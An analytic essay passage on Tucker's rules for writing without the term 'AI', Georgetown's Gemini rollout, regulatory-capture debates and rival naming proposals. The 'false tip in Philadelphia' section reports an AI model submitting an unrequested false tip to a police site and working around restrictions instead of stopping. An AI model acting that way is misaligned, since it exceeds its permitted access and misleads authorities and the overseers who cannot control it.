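The signatories include Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, two leaders of the Future of Life Institute; Simone Browne, a surveillance scholar; and Émile Torres, a critic of the movement Tegmark belongs to. Tegmark and Aguirre evidently believe that the danger is real and that a company can use it to sell itself. Another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, has a stake in the industry because he co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. The coalition also includes people who want AI built as fast as possible, so a signature doesn't show that someone fears superintelligence.

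Whether the executives are sincere is a separate matter. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from long experience of corporate spin that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jack Clark "aren't faking" their concern. That is one journalist's impression, and VandeHei and Allen's reporting on staff at OpenAI and Anthropic is better evidence. They report that many employees believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Employees who argue for halting the product are not helping to sell it. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by six weeks, a real sacrifice but a small one for a company that had just raised $81 billion.

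A warning about AI could be true even if it is insincere. Tucker wrote in 2023 that the real threats from chatbots had "absolutely nothing to do with smarter-than-human computers". In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to set up an emergency review group. Anthropic may gain from the publicity, but that has no bearing on whether the mathematics is correct.

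David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, shares Tucker's suspicion, though his politics differ from hers. According to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gets the rules meant to restrain it to work in its favor. He repeated the charge in late 2026, when Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block a model's training or release. Sacks argued that these measures impose fixed costs that large labs can absorb but makers of small custom models cannot.

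Sacks thinks fearful talk about AI leads to rules that only big companies can afford to follow, while Tucker thinks it prevents rules that would hurt those companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gives Sacks some support, noting that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process.

Amodei had answered the charge in August, telling critics that it "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", according to Fortune (2026), and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies. His November plan includes audits, which cost a small company proportionally more. But it would also have labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, which would mostly constrain the few leading companies.

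### Gemini at Georgetown

On 23 February 2026 Robert Groves, the interim president of Tucker's employer, Georgetown University, announced in *Generative AI at Georgetown* that the university would give faculty, staff and then students access to Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Tucker wrote an open letter to the students, a step she described as a risk. She argued that people who call AI inevitable are trying to make others submit to it.

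The idea was already in her 2023 essay, where she urged readers to resist even if they secretly believed the billionaires would win. Her suggestions included organising in church and library basements and filling the internet with nonsense poems to confuse the chatbots.

Georgetown University explains its decision by saying that AI has reshaped workplaces and teaching, that students arrive already using it and expect to graduate with the skills employers want, and that Georgetown should stay at the forefront of this "technological shift". Tucker could fairly object that Georgetown doesn't mention anyone who decided to cause the shift. Still, employers may want these skills, and a university that believes they do has an ordinary reason to teach them.

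Georgetown also gives Gemini only to staff and students who opt in, and lets faculty decide whether to allow it in their classes. In the university's message *Advancing Georgetown’s Human-Centered Approach to AI*, the interim provost promised to prepare students to question powerful tools as well as use them. The interim dean of the law school, which houses the Privacy Center, also signed the message.

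The Hoya, the student newspaper, reported the plans largely in the administrators' words. The Georgetown Voice (2026), a student magazine, was warier, pointing out that Groves had promised safeguards for university data without describing them. It also cited a survey in which nine in ten professors expected AI to weaken students' critical thinking. Groves had closed his message by invoking Pope Leo XIV, but the magazine noted that the pope's remarks were mostly wary and quoted his question about how to stop AI from merely concentrating "wealth and power in the hands of a few".

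The university has since published its terms. According to Georgetown University's *Policies and Responsible Use*, Google does not train its models on what people enter into Georgetown's Gemini, and the same confidentiality rules apply as for the university's other Google tools. Georgetown has not approved Gemini for protected health information. These terms address part of Tucker's worry about data, but they do not address dependence. Georgetown chose Gemini partly because it works inside Google Workspace, which the university already used, so the choice expanded an existing supplier's role. But members of a pilot group can also claim ChatGPT licences, according to Georgetown University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, and Groves said that more tools would follow.

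## What to write instead of "AI," and the objections

Tucker gave her staff four rules for writing without "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning", with a sample rewrite for each. She saw the change as a practice, not a taboo, and was tentative about the details. She offered the samples as things the Center "might" say and expected each new context to need a slightly different answer. She called the old terms "crutches" and admitted that she didn't know how losing them would affect the staff's thinking and writing.

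### The four rules

The first rule is to be as specific as possible about what a technology is and how it works. Instead of "face recognition uses artificial intelligence", the Center might write that tech companies train algorithms on "massive data sets" so that they can match pictures of people's faces. Readers then learn who builds the software and roughly how it works, but not whose faces were in the data or how often the matches are wrong. Tucker accepts some gaps like these. When a full explanation would interrupt the argument or go beyond the staff's expertise, they will point readers to an outside source.

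The second rule is to say so when corporate or government secrecy keeps the writer from understanding a technology. Tucker applies this to the sentence "employers are using AI to analyze workers' emotions". In her version, employers use software "advertised as having the ability to label workers' emotions" from photographs and video, and the Center doesn't know how the labelling works because the sellers call it a trade secret. This is probably the most useful of the four rewrites, because the writer reports what companies advertise without taking for granted that the software can read emotions.

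The third rule is to name the companies that make and spread the product. Instead of writing that states use AI to check the identities of people claiming unemployment benefits, the Center might write that states have contracts with a company called ID.me, which uses Amazon Rekognition, a face-matching algorithm. With those names, a claimant whose application stalls knows which company to complain about, and a reporter knows which contracts to ask for.

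Writers could add all the information in these rewrites and still use the term "AI." "ID.me, which uses Amazon's AI face-matching software" is nearly as informative as Tucker's sentence. She is betting that writers won't look up the company as long as they can write "AI" instead. That is plausible, but she offers no evidence about writers' habits beyond the Center's willingness to try.

The fourth rule is to attribute agency to the people who build and use a technology, "never to the technology itself". Tucker suggests replacing "machine learning" with "machine training", because training sounds like something a person does with a machine. The Gilbane Advisor, a weekly newsletter on content technology, featured her essay in March 2022. It called her guidelines reasonable but doubted that "machine training" helps.

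The doubt about "machine training" seems right. "Training" is already the usual word for one stage of the work, in which people fit the software to data. "Learning" is a loose metaphor, but it suggests the odd way the software ends up with behaviour nobody wrote down. "Machine training" makes it clearer that people are involved, but it no longer suggests that odd result.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

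That oddity matters more once a company lets its software act on real websites. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In July, according to Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

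A short summary of this news is "Claude sent the police a false tip." Under Tucker's rules, the summary might read: "Anthropic ran its text-generating software, Claude Haiku 4.5, with access to the live internet. The software submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it."

The short version sounds like a story about a badly behaved character with a human name. The longer one is better because it describes a company that connects software to the public internet and is slow to notice what comes out. Readers can also see that the company had a choice about access, and Anthropic did later suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A reporter following the rule about secrecy would also ask what task the staff had set and whether anyone was watching, and would tell readers if Anthropic wouldn't answer.

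The rule about agency is harder to apply. Strictly read, it rules out the second sentence of the rewrite, because the software does the submitting. But "Anthropic's staff submitted a false tip" would be untrue. "Anthropic's staff caused a false tip to reach the police" is true, but it would also describe an employee typing the tip as a prank. The incident was news because nobody had asked for the tip. Anthropic also found that in most of its cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A writer who left that out to keep all the active verbs for people would omit what a regulator most needs to know.

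The rule is defensible on a looser reading, in which "agency" means responsibility. People say that brakes fail and dams burst without blaming the brakes or the dam. In the same way, a reporter can write that the software submitted a tip nobody at Anthropic had requested, and that Anthropic is answerable for it. Tucker's "never" sounds stricter than this, and she objects elsewhere to verbs such as "deciding" and "predicting". Still, in her own face-recognition example, the algorithms match the images.

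### How the Center's own writing measured up

The Center published *American Dragnet*, its investigation of immigration surveillance, less than eight weeks after announcing the policy. *American Dragnet* is about a hundred pages long and keeps to the letter of the policy. In the main text and appendices, Wang and colleagues use the dropped terms only in the name of a company, Clearview AI. An endnote cites a journal with "machine learning" in its title.

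It also followed the rules on companies and secrecy well. The investigation was largely about contracts, so company names appear throughout. When the researchers couldn't find something out, they usually say who stopped them. For example, when they asked Maryland for records of ICE's searches of driver data, the state's public safety department sent them to the state police, who replied within a week that the public safety department should have the logs.

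The researchers did less well at being specific when they described their own software, which used machine learning to help find surveillance contracts among ICE's purchases. In the main text they call it "an algorithm trained on those known surveillance-related transactions", and in an appendix they write that they "trained a model". These descriptions are about as informative as the words "machine learning", because the researchers don't explain there what kind of model it was, which parts of a contract record it used or how often it was wrong.

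Just after that passage, the researchers describe a more routine task much better. ICE had recorded one contractor, the City of Philadelphia, under several spellings. The researchers name the program they used to merge such duplicates, OpenRefine, and the matching method, and say they corrected the results by hand. Another researcher could repeat most of that work. Both passages comply with the ban, but only this one gives the kind of detail the ban is supposed to produce.

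Wang and colleagues also sometimes attribute agency to software. They write that their model "flagged" vendors they had missed, and that algorithms "underperform" on the faces of women, young people and people with darker skin. These lapses are minor, and it is hard to see who they misled. "Face recognition" is a more interesting exception, because Tucker lists "recognizing" among the verbs that wrongly credit machines with thought, yet the investigation uses the phrase throughout. The Center presumably kept it because readers, officials and lawmakers know what it refers to, the same reason many people give for keeping "AI".

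### Responses and rival proposals

Published replies to Tucker's essay are hard to find, and so are organisations that copied the policy. In a brief reply, the Gilbane Advisor agreed that misuse of the terms is a problem, but not that all of it comes from the top, out of greed and a wish for control. It argued that lazy language is everywhere and is "a bigger problem".

The newsletter gives no evidence for that ranking, though Tucker has little for hers either. If laziness is the main cause, her account of who benefits from the word is somewhat weaker, but the case for her rules is somewhat stronger. Making a habit of checking who made the software is a good remedy for laziness, but would do much less to stop a company from being vague on purpose.

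Others have cited or listed the essay without adopting the policy. The Digital Government Hub, an online library, lists it under "Automation + AI". The study by Inie and colleagues comes closest to adopting the policy. It cites Tucker and uses "probabilistic automation" in its title as an alternative to "AI".

Most people who have made similar proposals want to change something other than one organisation's prose. Emily Bender wants scientists to change how they describe their research. In her newsletter *Calling All Mad Scientists* (2025), she describes a University of Washington professor whose hearing-aid research the university had publicised as AI. As far as Bender could tell, the work involved statistical modelling of sounds, amplification settings and users' feedback. That spring, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team in the US government was planning to rewrite the Social Security agency's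 computer code in months, probably with generative AI. Bender imagines a newspaper reader who sees both stories, concludes that "AIs" keep getting better, and so finds Musk's plan more believable.

Tucker worries that the word hides the people behind a product, while Bender worries that an unrelated product will benefit from a good one's reputation. The reader Bender imagines is plausible, but she cites no study of real readers. She also overstates the technical differences when she writes that models of protein folding and hearing-aid settings "really have nothing in common" with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. AlphaFold 2, the best-known protein program, and today's chatbots both rely on attention, a technique for working out which parts of the input are relevant to each other. In her later encyclopedia article, Bender concedes that some of the systems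 "use similar components".

In that article she argues that "AI" was a marketing term from its first use in the 1950s. John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a single name for several different research problems that would appeal to funders and set their work apart from Norbert Wiener's rival field of cybernetics. Bender declines to define AI and instead describes how people have used the idea.

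Ali Alkhatib, a researcher who writes about technology and power, keeps the term "AI" but redefines it. *Defining AI* (2024) treats AI as an ideological project that moves authority and autonomy from individuals to centralised institutions. This definition fits compulsory face scans for benefit claimants very well, but it seems to exclude a hearing aid that its wearer adjusts, however clever the software. The drawback is that it settles in advance whether a particular system shifts power, which people may want to investigate.

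In *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, Williams and Winters (2025) propose that bills name a type of technology, a setting or a harm. They work for the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Consumer Federation of America, two American advocacy groups. They argue that when lawmakers call everything AI, any bill looks like a vote on technological progress, and its opponents can warn that a rule about chatbots might prevent a cure for cancer. Their examples of specific laws include criminalising sexual deepfakes made without consent, requiring developers to test automated decision systems for accuracy and bias before selling them, and banning chatbots from conducting therapy.

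Legislators could use these suggestions as they are, which makes this the most practical of the proposals. It also shows how hard it is to be specific. Williams and Winters sort two dozen kinds of product into three categories, and they list ShotSpotter as a predictive policing system, although it uses microphones to locate gunfire that has already happened. They also keep "generative AI" as a category, and their suggested umbrella term, "automated systems", is at least as broad as the term they want to replace.

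Other writers replace the name. Krycho, in *Naming Policy*, uses "large language models" when referring to that kind of system. He accepts "artificial" but thinks "intelligence" brings in centuries of dubious claims about what it is to be human. Stefano Quintarelli, an Italian technologist and former member of parliament, proposed "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences", or SALAMI. The joke works because it sounds absurd to ask whether a salami will develop feelings. In everyday use, SALAMI would be no clearer than "AI", and two of its words, "learning" and "inferences", also describe machines as if they thought.

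### Objections to giving up the word

One objection is that people already use "AI" and roughly know what it refers to. The programmer Simon Willison defended the term on these grounds in January 2024, in a post called *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence*. Days later, in *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence*, Willison (2024) apologised for the first version's tone, which he called "rude and unfair" to people who argue against the term, and agreed that they have many good arguments. He still chose to "give in to the larger cultural momentum" and spend his time explaining what the systems do. He had found that more accurate terms, such as "large language model", are less widely understood.

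Willison now calls this a personal choice, and Tucker never asked the public to follow her, so they disagree less than it first appears. They also both want readers to understand the technology. Tucker could point out that AI researchers have managed without the label before. According to Bender, when funding dried up after critical government reviews in the 1960s and 1970s, work on problems such as speech and image processing continued, often under other names. But those researchers were mostly writing for each other. Willison's point is stronger for an advocacy group, which has to reach people who have heard only the term "AI".

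A related objection is that laws and search engines use the word. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to "AI systems", and a lawyer can hardly explain it without using that term. Under its rules, the Center could keep the term when discussing a statute, as it kept "Clearview AI" as a name. Much of the Act also deals with particular uses, which lends some support to Tucker's case. It bans software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and this is very close to her own example.

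The usefulness of "AI" as a search term is more mixed. Someone looking for Tucker's essay will probably type "AI", which is presumably why the Digital Government Hub files it there. For investigators, the term is often too vague, and an official who received a request for "all records about AI" could reasonably have asked what it meant. Wang and colleagues asked licensing departments for records on "facial recognition" and for contracts with companies such as Thomson Reuters and the parent of LexisNexis. They searched for surveillance purchases using words such as "biometric", then used vendors' identification numbers to find their other contracts. The term "AI" doesn't appear in the template requests.

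Critics can also say that the substitutes are vague. "Algorithm" covers any step-by-step procedure, including long division, and "model" is just as vague. The Center's account of its own contract-finding software shows that a writer can give up "AI" and still tell the reader very little. Tucker can reply that her rules ask for a description rather than a synonym. "Software that compares a claimant's selfie with the photo on their licence" is clear without any technical noun. But it is long, and a writer who mentions the software forty times in an article will soon need a shorter name for it.

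Tucker also wants to drop "machine learning", but she barely argues for it. She says that "learning" suggests a computer doing something on its own, and offers "machine training" instead. But "machine learning" has a fairly definite technical meaning. Bender, who rejects "AI" altogether, still uses "machine learning" for methods that extract patterns from data and apply them to new cases. Tucker also quotes a passage by Meredith Whittaker that weakens her argument here. Whittaker complains that companies rebranded machine learning as AI, which makes "machine learning" the plainer name that the marketing obscured. Tucker's case would have been stronger if she had kept "machine learning" and banned only the other two terms.

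The objection that has grown most since 2022 is that some systems have many uses. Each of Tucker's examples does one job, such as matching faces or labelling emotions. Bender still wrote in 2026 that the technologies sold as AI are "all purpose-built". That is true of a number-plate reader, but a single chatbot model can translate a letter, write code, describe a photograph and fill in a web form. Williams and Winters list text generators, companion chatbots and software agents separately, although a company could build all of them on the same model.

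A writer describing a single event can name the model, the company running it and the task, as in the Philadelphia case. Being this specific is harder when writing rules for a model before anyone knows what people will do with it. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, sorted systems mainly by their intended purpose. The final law has a separate chapter on "general-purpose AI models", because a model with no particular purpose did not fit that scheme. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed letting governments block a risky model's training, and at that stage there would be no user, setting or harm to name. A writer following Tucker's rules could avoid "AI" by saying "models that companies train for general use", but would still need a name for the whole class.
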